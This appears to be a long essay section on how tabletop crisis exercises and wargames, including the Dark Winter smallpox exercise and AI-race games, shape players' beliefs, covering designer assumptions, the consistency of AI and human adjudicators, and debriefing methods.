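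A rare check of an old planning game reached a similar conclusion. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared the results of a game that RAND played six times in 1962 with the forces that the United States and the Soviet Union actually built. In the game, two sides built up their military forces over ten imagined years. The main causes of the differences included policy changes and new technologies that nobody had foreseen, and a seventh run would not have revealed them. The organisers meant the game as an orientation, not a forecast, and it had no role-playing, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether role-players can predict human choices.

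Agreement between games that differ is more persuasive. War on the Rocks describes a series of American games about Vietnam in the 1960s that reached much the same result even though the players, the situation and the design changed. In 1962, two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident led to open American intervention, the team playing the communist side explained that it aimed to win "even though it might take years", while the American side seemed to aim only at not losing. The case is impressive, but people remember it because the war went that way, and nobody has counted the games that agreed with one another and were wrong.

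Most policy games have been run only once, but Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed the game in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* so that they could change key variables and run it again.

In teaching, the harm a misleading game does depends on the lesson. Any version of the crisis lets players practise calling the right office or sharing information with a rival agency. But a team that closes the airports and then gets a lucky dice roll may conclude that closing airports works.

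### A vivid story makes its own events seem likelier

Levine's worry that players would mistake the plausible for the probable has experimental support. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who had imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who had imagined Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had found that people who explain how an event might happen come to expect it, and attributed this to the act of explaining. Carroll argued that making the event easier to picture is enough, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic.

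Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory ended up closer to the truth, but only because their instructions had named the right man. They knew no more than the other students. A vivid exercise likewise shifts players' expectations towards its scenario, whether or not they had been neglecting the risk. This is the problem with the usual defence of such exercises, that people neglect catastrophes and need a push. Players who started out too complacent will leave better calibrated, but those who started out about right will leave too afraid.

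The effect can extend to behaviour. In 1982 Gregory and colleagues asked homeowners to picture themselves enjoying cable television, and those who did were more likely to subscribe afterwards.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found in 1985 that when a disease had symptoms that were hard to picture, people who tried to imagine catching it judged it less likely than people who had only read about it. A confusing game about an abstract danger could therefore lower players' estimates. The experiments on imagining events also all used short mental exercises, mostly about familiar things. A three-hour game might have a larger effect, because repeated imagining strengthens the effect, or a smaller one, if players treat the game as theatre.

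A long scenario can also mislead players because each added step makes it less likely but easier to believe. Suppose a pandemic story needs four things to go wrong, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have. The chance of the whole story is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%, but players live through all four events in one afternoon. Rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Players also come to believe the numbers in the story, even when these are assumptions, like the rate at which smallpox spread in *Dark Winter*.

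Planners often respond by working through several contrasting scenarios. It is unsettled whether this improves judgement. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire and colleagues, 2023), researchers who ran an experiment on scenarios and the conjunction fallacy argue with Paul Schoemaker about his influential 1993 study. They say a 2015 study, which used a different scenario procedure, did not replicate his results, and he accuses them of misdescribing it.

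This argument counts against using games to teach at least as much as against using them as evidence. An analyst who knows about the effect can avoid inferring probabilities from a game, but players cannot avoid the effect as easily, because it changes their own sense of what is likely.

### Confidence grows faster than knowledge

The last argument is that over several games, players, designers and sponsors become surer of their views, though nothing in the process makes those views more accurate. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Robert Rubel calls gaming a craft that has not become a discipline, in which amateurs and even con artists can produce large, expensive games that look successful but are worthless. Sponsors who have paid for a game have little reason to invite criticism, and critics have no agreed theory to base it on. Rubel does not think most games are fatally flawed, but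 he objects that the field has no accepted criteria for telling which ones are.

Research on expertise suggests why experience may not fix this. According to the blog post on Wright's commentary, Bolger and Wright looked at 20 studies of expert judgement and found that performance was good in six, poor in nine and mixed in five. The successes included weather forecasting, bridge and betting odds. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts do well when the judgement is part of their daily work and can be learned. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who has run forty games about nuclear war or advanced AI has never found out whether one of them was right. Green's game theorists fit the pattern, since those with more than five years' experience were right 29% of the time and the newer ones 38%.

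Overconfidence in games is starting to matter more, at least in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution, members of Congress, including Mike Gallagher, have argued for making wargames a standard part of budgeting and lawmaking. Levine had in mind readers like a committee that has to settle a budget.

People can also trust games too little. Before the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator in 1999, executives at the competing firm Contact Energy role-played the managers of the new companies. They ignored the results because the behaviour was so different from what they expected. One of their managers told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", which they learned only after ignoring it had hurt them. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people interested in conflict to guess how accurate the predictions of game theorists and student role-players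 would be, the median guesses were 50% and 40%. The actual figures were 31% and 62%.

Sceptics are right that people's confidence in a game is a poor guide to its accuracy, but wrong if they assume that people always trust games too much. When a game is used as evidence, researchers can write down what it implies and check it later, as Brown and Paxson did. Teaching has no equally simple remedy. A nurse who learns a bad habit in a simulated emergency will probably discover it while treating real patients, or a colleague will, but an official who learns one in an exercise about a rogue AI may keep it and grow more sure of it until she faces a real emergency.

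## How much designers and facilitators shape what players conclude

Before play, designers choose the players' roles, write the crisis, define success and decide how much each player may know. During play, a facilitator decides, often in seconds, whether players' actions work. When an official picks up a false idea about rogue AI in an exercise, it often comes from one of these choices. There are arguments for and against each choice, and for most of them the only evidence is what organisers noticed while running sessions.

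### Roles and guests

Players can play themselves or someone else. METR's researchers played themselves because they wanted to learn about their own work. In Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox exercise, Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, also played himself. When state and federal players argued over vaccine and the isolation of patients, he told the others that governors were "not going to permit you to make our states leper colonies", according to *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. People who play themselves know the law, the staff and the old grudges, but they also have a real reputation to protect, so they may be slow to try a policy they oppose in their job.

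Playing a rival can show players why that rival behaves as it does. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI, think this makes players more empathetic and less attached to simple stories about who is to blame. But players may portray a role inaccurately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. Players were more confident in some roles than in others, and the facilitators doubt that the confident portrayals were more accurate.

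Who is invited also affects how a game unfolds. In the same games, players with a technical background often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while players from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. An organiser who invites mostly engineers is therefore likely to get a game about what AI can do, and may mistake the players' focus for evidence of what matters.

### Script, scoring and secrets

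An open scenario gives players freedom but makes sessions hard to compare, as the early, nearly rule-free Intelligence Rising games showed. Software can ease this trade-off. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates, on a web platform that can branch the story according to what a team does. Designers still have to write every branch. They found this hard because they were used to thinking about what happens next, and now had to specify what happens if a team never takes the expected action.

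Designers who didn't find out what trainees needed tended to build exercises about topics that interested the designers themselves. In cybersecurity, they can correct this by reading incident reports. Designers of engineered-pandemic exercises have no such reports, so their own interests have more influence on what players come to see as the main problem.

Intelligence Rising gives each team victory conditions to pursue, along with collective-loss conditions under which everybody loses. The collective-loss conditions show players that a shared disaster is possible, which a contest with only winners and losers would hide. But the facilitators report that governments build up military and cyber strength partly because these count towards victory. They also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss, and say that deceit is to be expected in such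 a game. A player may leave convinced that great powers cannot trust each other, when some of the distrust came from the scoring.

Secret moves let players experience surprise, which is a large part of real intelligence work. Thefts late in the game are common in Intelligence Rising, and its facilitators say many players leave with a new respect for cybersecurity after them. How strongly players learn this lesson depends on how often the facilitator lets hackers succeed.

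Designers can also hide facts by giving them to only one player. In Dark Winter, only the player representing the director of central intelligence received a memo saying that the outbreak did not appear to have come from the Chinese government. If he had failed to mention it, the council would have kept worrying about China. This resembles how agencies work, but it lets one forgetful player change what a whole group concludes.

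### Length, setting and realism

A short exercise attracts busy people and is easy to repeat. A long one leaves time for decisions to have consequences, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a full-scale wargame lasting several days can take a year to plan. There is little evidence about how length affects learning. Vykopal and colleagues mention six exercises on ransomware, lasting 20 to 70 minutes, whose 90 participants found them valuable but too short. One person who had played both a 90-minute AI game and one of the AI Futures Project's games, which took more than six hours, thought they had perhaps learned about as much from each. This is one player's impression, and because both games covered the same subject, what the player learned from one was not independent of the other. The same player was frustrated that in both games the results of creative strategies depended on the facilitator's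 quick judgements, so the longer game had not solved that problem.

Intelligence Rising moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic and returned to meeting rooms in 2022. The facilitators thought in-person players were more engaged, because email distracted them less, and more creative, because teammates argued with each other more easily. Facilitators also found it easier to follow the whole story in a room than across many video chats and private messages. They did not think the setting directly changed how the stories turned out. Nobody assigned groups to one setting or the other, and the return to meeting rooms came later in the series, when players knew more about AI and the facilitators had more practice, either of which could explain part of the difference.

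There is much better evidence on realism, though it comes from medicine. In 2002 Edward Matsumoto and colleagues in Toronto taught 40 final-year medical students to remove a stone from a model of the urinary tract. One group had only a lecture. Another practised on a lifelike model costing 3,700 Canadian dollars, and a third on one made from a cup, drinking straws and latex for about 20 dollars. Both practice groups did better than the lecture group and did not differ significantly from each other.

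In 2012, Geoff Norman, Kelly Dore and Lawrence Grierson reviewed 24 studies that compared expensive medical simulators with cheaper ones for teaching heart examination by listening, surgical technique and emergency management. Practice on either kind was better than no practice. The expensive simulators had an average advantage of only 1 or 2%, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference between the two.

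The cheap model presumably worked because it preserved the hard part of the task, steering the instrument. In a pandemic exercise, the equivalent would be the decisions officials must make with limited time and information, so a designer can probably do without a studio and actors. But the medical studies can't establish whether the designer has chosen the right decisions to include. A cheap model of the urinary tract can leave things out only because doctors know what the real one is like and which parts matter.

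In 2025, a panel of 16 specialists in crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and debriefing are important, but declined to endorse realism as essential, according to *Thumb on the scale* by Epstein (2026), who helped run the panel. Realism may also strengthen a vivid story's tendency to make its events seem more likely. At Dark Winter, tension in the room rose noticeably when the players saw the first fictional newscast.

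### Who adjudicates

Players see only the results the adjudicator announces. The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin therefore argues that the adjudicator is "the dominant player", and that researchers should study adjudicators' behaviour as they study everyone else's. Epstein, who works with the Long Game Project, an Australian group that publishes exercises, tested how much rulings depend on the adjudicator by having AI systems rule repeatedly on the same actions.

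He took 378 actions from nine games about AI agents that broke into another company's servers. Players in this game state how likely an action is to succeed and list reasons for and against. The rulebook turns the stated odds into a target for a 20-sided die. Odds of 60% give a target of (100 − 60) ÷ 5 + 1 = 9, because 12 of the 20 faces show 9 or more. Each reason in favour then adds one point to the roll and each reason against subtracts one, up to a limit of three.

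Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only who set the target. In one version, an AI could adjust the rulebook's result. In another, it set the target from its own judgement, as a free adjudicator would. In one case, an action with a roll of 10 succeeded under the rulebook, since 10 plus 2 beats 9, but failed when Gemini 3.1 Pro used its own judgement and set the target at 12. Epstein also had each AI make every ruling again to see how often it contradicted itself.

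| AI adjudicator | Outcomes that changed on a second run, when the AI adjusted the rulebook | Outcomes that changed on a second run, when the AI judged freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A free adjudicator that judged the same 42-action game twice would reverse about six of its own rulings on average. The share of rulings that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher when one AI replaced the other, a difference too small to establish with nine games.

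These reversals are easy to overlook because they mostly cancel out. A panel of four AIs changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only 8. Conclusions that rested on more rulings were less affected. In the published games, players always adopted a condition on releasing future agents, a result that rested on 190 rulings and held in every adjudicator's first run. The finding that a new generation of agents took up its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings, and it occurred in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel.

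Strict rules remove the inconsistency but introduce their own bias. On average, the players thought their actions had a 58.5% chance of success, while the rulebook gave those actions 74.3%, apparently because each extra reason in favour added five percentage points. Anyone who played this game would learn from that one rule that plans work more often than people expect.

Epstein used AI adjudicators and did not compare them with human umpires. He measured how much their rulings varied but could not tell which were correct. His players followed a script, so a changed ruling could not affect what they did next. In a live game, one reversed ruling can change what all the players do next, so the influence on the course of the game is probably larger than these percentages.

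### Dark Winter

When designers script an exercise's events in advance, the assumptions in the script shape what players conclude more than adjudication does. One example is Dark Winter, held on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and David Gergen, who had advised several presidents, played the national security advisor. Several dozen observers from public health and national security watched.

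The designers also had parts in the exercise, according to the script published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense. Tara O'Toole played the deputy health secretary, who briefed the president on the epidemic and his options. Thomas Inglesby presented the facts about smallpox, and Randy Larsen summarised the news. The designers therefore presented their own assumptions to the players while playing trusted government experts.

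The story has three sessions:

- On 9 December 2002, Iraqi troops are massing near Kuwait when doctors confirm 20 cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City and suspect 30 more in three states. The government has 12 million doses of vaccine. O'Toole offers three plans. Vaccinating only contacts and essential workers would leave 8.9 million doses, vaccinating the affected cities 6.1 million, and also sending supplies to every state 1.4 million.
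- On 15 December there are 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 people have died. Under political pressure, officials have vaccinated more widely, and only 1.25 million doses remain. Crowds riot at vaccination sites, and the governor of Texas closes the border with Oklahoma.
- On 22 December there are 16,000 cases in 25 states and the vaccine has run out, with no more due for at least four weeks. A defector blames Iraq. Anonymous letters threaten new attacks unless American forces leave the Gulf region.

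The final script has one version of each session, with no branch for a council that refused to widen vaccination. Players could debate how to use the vaccine, but the script does not show how a stricter policy would have turned out.

In the exercise's final projection, O'Toole told the council to expect 3,000 cases by the end of the first generation of infections, then 30,000, then 300,000, and 3 million by 6 February, with a million deaths. Each generation was ten times as large as the one before, so each patient was infecting about ten others. In her first briefing, she had put the historical figure higher, at 13 to 20. The notes for the projection include a caveat that its numbers are "highly speculative".

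### How contagious was smallpox?

Many epidemiologists thought ten infections per patient was far too high. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told *Scientific American* in "Uncertain Threat" that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, because most were too ill to leave their beds by the time they became infectious. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

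Published reviews mostly support him. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox*, looked at 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The first patients infected a median of two people, and most outbreaks had fewer than five cases. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say a patient seldom infects as many as five others, even in winter. In a model published in 2001, CDC researchers assumed that each patient would infect three others.

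There are also arguments for the figure of ten. The outbreaks in the 2006 review happened when many people had been vaccinated, whereas O'Toole's team estimated that 80% of Americans were now susceptible. A few patients also infected very many people, up to 38 in the same review. Inglesby told the players about a German hospital where one patient infected 30 people without leaving his room, though *Scientific American* gives 19 for what seems to be the same outbreak, in Meschede in 1970. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses 6.87, from an earlier estimate with a range of 4.52 to 10.1. Ten is therefore near the top of the range for smallpox spreading freely among people with no immunity. Researchers do not know how quickly it would spread in a rich modern country.

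Ten was therefore a defensible figure for the first days of an attack. It is harder to defend keeping it at ten for three more generations, while the government was tracing contacts, isolating patients and closing schools. The table below starts from O'Toole's 3,000 cases and adds three more generations at different rates. The last row uses the rates that Dark Winter's lead designers adopted four years later for another smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm.

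| New infections per case | Total cases after four generations |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 3.3 million |
| 6.87 | about 1.1 million |
| 3 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 45,000 |
| 3 at first, then 0.25 | about 15,000 |

The highest total is more than 200 times the lowest, and the players had no way to know this. Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, reports that even veterans of Pentagon exercises felt out of their element because they knew little about epidemics. They were therefore poorly placed to question where the number came from.

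Players would have learned some of the same lessons with a lower infection rate. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, the CDC model from 2001, reports that health officials in past outbreaks vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case. At that rate, 12 million doses are enough for about 5,600 cases. If each of the first 3,000 patients infected three others, there would already be 12,000 cases, so the country would still have run out of vaccine. This calculation is rough because the number vaccinated per case varied from 9 to more than 100,000. It suggests that the shortage depended more on the size of the attack, which the designers also chose, while the projection of 3 million cases depended on the infection rate.

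The anthropologist Ronald Barrett made a different criticism. The designers drew on an outbreak in Yugoslavia but left out that it had mainly struck marginalised Albanians in Kosovo, who already had few public-health services. He thought this omission turned attention to violence and emergency measures and away from the social conditions that let the disease spread.

### What reached Washington

O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that they built the exercise to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack. According to Pitt Med, it was also meant to shock influential people with a plausible scenario for which the country was unprepared. O'Toole told the magazine that it "succeeded magnificently."

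Nunn testified to Congress a month afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing. Pitt Med reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of that briefing, and that the country later had 300 million doses. The timing suggests a link, but the magazine belongs to the university that had recently hired O'Toole, and officials then had other reasons to fear terrorists. The CDC had already signed a contract for 40 million doses, as O'Toole's team told the players in June. The exercise may have made the order larger or faster, but it was not the only cause.

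A second policy, the government's voluntary programme to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases, depended more directly on how fast smallpox spreads. According to Scientific American, the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had referred to Dark Winter several times. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers and then only people who had been near a patient. The Dark Winter briefing put the rate of serious complications from the vaccine at up to one in every 5,000 people. At that rate, the government's plan would have caused up to about 2,100 serious complications before any attack, and Lane's up to about 8. Far fewer people were vaccinated than the government had planned, and the total was closer to Lane's proposal.

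### The world or the designer's assumptions

Players of World Climate are in a better position than Nunn's council, because anyone can check C-ROADS, the game's climate model, against past measurements. But there is no record to confirm that governments would bargain as the players did, or would raise their pledges on seeing the first result. The facilitator also makes sure that players see a successful outcome, so what they learn about diplomacy reflects the designer's optimism.

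Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise, used a rate of ten new infections per case. Critics could object to that figure by looking up old outbreaks, although the records did not settle what would happen in a modern city. For an engineered virus, the designers must choose the infection rate, the death rate and how well any treatment works, and critics have little besides their own judgement with which to challenge those choices.

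In games about advanced AI, facilitators may have to judge whether a new AI is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising's facilitators differed somewhat in how they decided this, so two groups with identical strategies could leave with different ideas of how dangerous the technology is. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk from AI, and they sped up the technology tree partly to change players' expectations. If players then expect faster progress, that is evidence that the game is persuasive, but not evidence of how fast AI will progress. Events up to 2024 supported the designers' view of AI progress, but players in 2020 could not have known that they would.

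Players still learn things from such a game that do not depend on the odds. They may find out that nobody in the room knows which agency can order a data centre to shut down, or that two allies want incompatible treaties. These are facts about the players and their institutions that the designer did not put into the game. The problem is that players may also come to believe the game's odds, because both kinds of lesson feel the same during play.

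### What designers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to publish the assumptions. The designers of Dark Winter did this for Atlantic Storm, which they held on 14 January 2005 with current and former officials playing transatlantic leaders. The Center for Health Security (2022), which O'Toole and Inglesby's group later became, explains that the designers assumed three new infections per case at first and 0.25 in the next generation, because vaccination and other measures would have begun to work. Readers who disagree with these figures can recalculate the results. But according to the header of the UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Atlantic Storm Scenario Planning Assumptions* (2005), the organisers handed the document out at the end of the exercise, after the leaders had made their decisions. Handing it out at the start would give away the plot, though the designers could disclose the infection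 rate and its range without revealing where the terrorists strike next.

Disclosure has limits because warnings are easily lost when a result is retold. The notes to Dark Winter's projection called it highly speculative, but the press still reported the 3 million cases as something the exercise "predicts". Epstein proposes more specific disclosure, in which organisers state how the adjudicator reached rulings, how often the same adjudicator reversed itself and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. Most of this comes from records that organisers already keep, and the reversal rate needs one extra run. His results suggest that this disclosure would have warned readers about the finding that depended on 15 rulings.

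Organisers can also bring in rival facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop games on the future of AI so that people can compare the lessons, and wargaming handbooks recommend rotating adjudicators. Epstein's experiments give rotation only modest support, since switching from one AI adjudicator to another mattered less than whether the AI had to start from a rulebook. Human facilitators with opposing views on AI risk may differ far more than two language models do. A shared rulebook would make them more consistent, but their sessions would then reflect the views of whoever wrote it, so rival facilitators would need to write their own rules as well as run the sessions.

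A third approach is to vary the assumptions. Experts who built smallpox models for the American government agreed fairly easily on scenarios but found it much harder to agree on numbers, according to *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*. They therefore ran sensitivity analyses, which show how much the results change when a number changes. An exercise could do the same by giving half the groups an infection rate of three and the other half a rate of ten. If both halves gave the same advice, such as buying more vaccine, that advice would not depend on the disputed figure. This approach requires twice as many sessions and works only for assumptions that the designers know they have made.

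Outside reviewers can find assumptions that designers have overlooked. Vykopal and colleagues take a small step towards this by recommending more than one designer, so that they can challenge each other's ideas. Expertise inside the team is not enough. D. A. Henderson, who led the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox, had founded the Johns Hopkins centre that designed Dark Winter, but Lane, another veteran of eradication, still thought the exercise's central number was wrong. Reviewers are more useful if they are likely to disagree with the designers, and they need to see the script before the exercise. Lane's objections appeared in Scientific American only after the government had announced its vaccination plan.

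When none of this has happened, the facilitator can still use the debriefing to tell players which numbers were guesses and ask which of their conclusions would change if the guesses were wrong.

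## What the debriefing adds

One job of the debriefing is to tell players which numbers were guesses. Players also need time to step out of roles such as the president or the Chinese government, let their feelings settle, agree on what happened, work out why, and decide which parts of it would hold outside the game. World Climate allows a full hour for this, but debriefings are often much shorter. Robot Insurgency has only a brief look back at the first turn's advice.

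Fanning and Gaba (2007), in *The Role of Debriefing in Simulation-Based Learning*, trace debriefing to three sources. Armies questioned soldiers who came back from a mission and used the answers to plan the next one. They also had soldiers retell a traumatic battle together, hoping to spare them lasting harm and return them quickly to the front. Experimental psychologists who had deceived their subjects had a duty to tell them the truth afterwards, a step they called dehoaxing. Crisis exercises need something similar. If a player finishes a smallpox exercise sure that every patient infects ten others because the organisers wrote that into the scenario, the organisers are best placed to correct her before she goes home.

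### Getting out of the role

Colleagues may spend four hours of Intelligence Rising lying to each other as the United States and China, then work together the next morning. If one broke a treaty during the game, the other may still resent them for it. Facilitators therefore clearly mark the end of play. They collect name badges, move people to new chairs and ask them to describe their role in the third person, so that "I refused" becomes "the health secretary refused". World Climate's facilitator changes clothes and breaks up the delegations. These practices come from practitioners' experience, and none of the trials described below tested them.

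Strong feelings can also block analysis. Fanning and Gaba warn that the person in the "hot seat" tends to stay absorbed in her own version of events, and that a group without a facilitator may have trouble getting past description. They advise giving her time to talk it out, then moving the discussion from the person to the event without cutting her off. They want to keep some emotion, because they think adults usually have to be moved by an experience to learn from it. But about half the participants in one study they cite found simulation stressful and intimidating, and a similar share feared the judgement of the instructor and their peers. Officials who play in front of rival agencies have at least as much reason to worry.

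A debriefing of this kind is not therapy. It has a different purpose from Mitchell's critical incident stress debriefing, which emergency crews use after real disasters and for which the evidence is weak. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* (2025), a systematic review, describes earlier findings on debriefing and mental health as mixed and the studies as seriously flawed. A facilitator should not count on a group discussion to cure a player's real distress.

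### From an experience to a lesson

David Kolb's learning cycle has four stages: concrete experience, reflective observation, abstract conceptualisation and active experimentation. In a smallpox exercise, for example, a player acting as health secretary might experience running out of vaccine in the second turn. Reflecting on this, she notices that she agreed to vaccinate whole cities after two governors shouted at her. She generalises that once one city gets vaccine, every other city will demand it. She then experiments with that idea, perhaps by proposing in her real job that states agree on a sharing rule before any outbreak.

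Play provides only the first of these stages, and the debriefing is meant to provide the reflection and the general idea. The last stage requires another round of play or a chance to apply the idea at work, and people who attend a single two-hour exercise about a rogue AI may get neither.

Linda Lederman, a communication scholar, analysed debriefing in a 1992 article. According to Fanning and Gaba, she identified seven elements: the debriefer, the participants, the experience, its impact on them, their recollection of it, their report of it, and time. It makes sense to separate recollection from report, because a player may remember misreading a memo but not mention it in front of her minister. Time matters because people see an experience differently after an hour than after a month.

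Lederman also divided the discussion into three phases. Participants first recall systematically, in their own words, what happened and what they did. The discussion then becomes more intense and personal as they explore what they felt. Finally, they compare the exercise with real life and ask how to apply it.

Many other authors have proposed debriefing sequences, and eCampusOntario's *Debriefing Model Examples* (2022) presents several. The "3D" model runs through defusing, discovering and deepening. Petranek's version, which Fanning and Gaba list, has seven steps: events, emotions, empathy, explanations, everyday applicability, employment of information and evaluation. The sequences mostly move from what happened to why it happened and then to what it means elsewhere, but they differ on whether feelings or facts come first. After a game in which players have betrayed each other, starting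 with feelings is probably safer, because an angry player may use the reconstruction of events to retaliate.

Most of these models come from teaching, and in medical training it is reasonable to assume that a simulated patient behaves much like a real one. When an exercise is about an event nobody has seen, players also need to question the exercise itself. Simon and Budke (2026), in *How playing and debriefing/reflecting on two escape games influenced students’ perceptions*, use a four-step model in which players reflect on how the game works, compare it with the real world, discuss what a game can and cannot teach about the subject, and then examine their own behaviour.

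### A question plan for one hour

A debriefing after a smallpox exercise like Dark Winter could combine these steps as follows.

| Minutes | Purpose | What the facilitator asks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Leave the role | How did it feel to hold that office? What did you do in the role that you would not do yourself? |
| 5 | Write alone | Which decision mattered most, and why? What are you least sure of? |
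| 10 | Reconstruct | What did you know when you chose a vaccination plan? Who knew something the others didn't? |
| 15 | Explain | Why that plan and not a narrower one? What would have changed your mind? Who disagreed and kept quiet? |
| 10 | Question the game | The script assumed that each patient infects ten others, and some experts think it is two or three. Which decisions would you change? What did the script prevent you from doing? |
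| 10 | Carry over | Who would make this decision where you work? Which of the gaps you found exist today? |
| 5 | Commit | What will you do about one of them, by when, and whom will you tell? |

Players hear the disputed infection rate after the reconstruction, because hearing it earlier may change how they describe what they were thinking. Most of the questions begin with "what", "which" or "why", because yes-or-no questions tend to end the discussion.

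For an exercise on AI, the questions about the game need the most rewriting. After Robot Insurgency, a facilitator might ask, "You wanted a way to trace the attack. Would a real committee also have lacked one, or did you lack it because we hid the culprit?" After Intelligence Rising, the obvious question is whether the players who released a dangerous AI on the last turn would have waited if the game had lasted five more turns.

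Armies and hospitals often debrief in a simpler order. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, lists the four main questions: what participants expected to happen, what did happen, what went well and why, and what they could improve and how. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, also recommends that debriefings reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals.

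This order works best when there is a standard to compare with. Fanning and Gaba distinguish objectives that organisers set in advance, such as a technical skill, from objectives that emerge during the simulation. When the objective is set in advance, the group can measure how far it fell short and discuss how to close the gap. When objectives emerge during play, the facilitator has few prior ideas about what players should have done, so the discussion has to start from what happened. A drill on an evacuation plan has objectives set in advance, but in nearly all exercises on engineered pandemics or rogue AI, the objectives emerge during play.

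### Talk, private writing and the report

Group discussion takes place while memories are fresh, and players can put together facts that each of them held separately. Because it is public, though, people guard what they say. Fanning and Gaba note that private writing allows reflection free from the "ridicule or rejection" possible in a group. Petranek had his students keep a journal on the 8 to 12 simulations they played in a semester. He also encouraged people who had attended one of his workshops to write a letter about it, which arrived in the post two or three months later. But nobody corrects a journal, so someone who misunderstood why the vaccine ran out can write at length about the wrong cause.

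The after-action report is for people who were not at the game. Its writer has to turn notes about one afternoon into claims about an organisation, making a stronger claim at each step. The writer might start from a note such as "14:10. Governor asks who can order Texas to reopen its border. Attorney general unsure. Four minutes, no answer."

- The notetaker has recorded an observation, which a second notetaker or a recording can confirm.
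- In the debriefing, the facilitator asks whether the real attorney general's staff would know. If a player who has worked there says they have a memo on it, the confusion came from playing without staff, and the writer leaves it out or reports it as an artefact.
- If nobody can name an answer, and the same thing happens in three sessions out of four, the writer has a finding, which is that officials may not know who has this authority.
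- The recommendation, that the Justice Department should settle the question and circulate the answer, goes further again, because it assumes that a written answer would have helped. Whether anybody carries it out is a separate problem.

RAND compares notes from different runs, which shows whether an observation recurs. Because every run uses the same scenario, the comparison can't show whether the exercise caused the observation. Asking the players is an easy way to find out, but it has to happen before they leave.

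### Does the learning happen in the debriefing?

Fanning and Gaba describe a survey of 14 European medical simulation centres in which every respondent called the debriefing the most important part of realistic simulator training and said that a bad one could harm the trainee. The respondents were experienced debriefers judging their own work, so the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are better evidence.

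*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals and teams. Sessions counted as debriefings only if they involved participants actively, aimed at improvement rather than judgement, dealt with specific events, and drew on more than one source of information. Keeping a diary did not qualify. The average session lasted about 18 minutes. Debriefing improved performance by d = 0.67, a medium to large effect.

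Three studies reported effects between 2.8 and 4.7, and without them the average falls to 0.54. One was by Qudrat-Ullah, who studies simulations in which players manage a shared resource. Fanning and Gaba describe an experiment of his in which 39 people ran a simulated fishing fleet while overfishing threatened the stock. The debriefed group did better on all four measures, including task performance and knowledge of how the system worked. Overfishing is closer to catastrophic risk than resuscitation is, but an effect as large as his is hard to take at face value.

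Tannenbaum and Cerasoli express the effect size of 0.67 as a 25% improvement. The percentage describes a change in rank. A person in the middle of the group would overtake about a quarter of the others, but her work would not necessarily be 25% better. Others repeat the figure, and *“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths*, a study of beliefs about debriefing in hospitals, says that debriefings improve performance by 20 to 25% on average.

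*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The average of its 107 effects was 0.79. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had counted only performance, such as simulator scores, hospital records and supervisors' ratings. Keiser and Arthur also included knowledge, teamwork and attitudes, but the examples of attitudes that QIC-WD gives are satisfaction and confidence. Neither average measures whether people's beliefs about a danger became more accurate.

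Many of the studies in the 2013 analysis also did not assign people to groups at random. Studies that relied on ratings found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for those that used objective measures, so raters' subjective judgments may account for part of the benefit.

#### A trial with a group that got no debriefing

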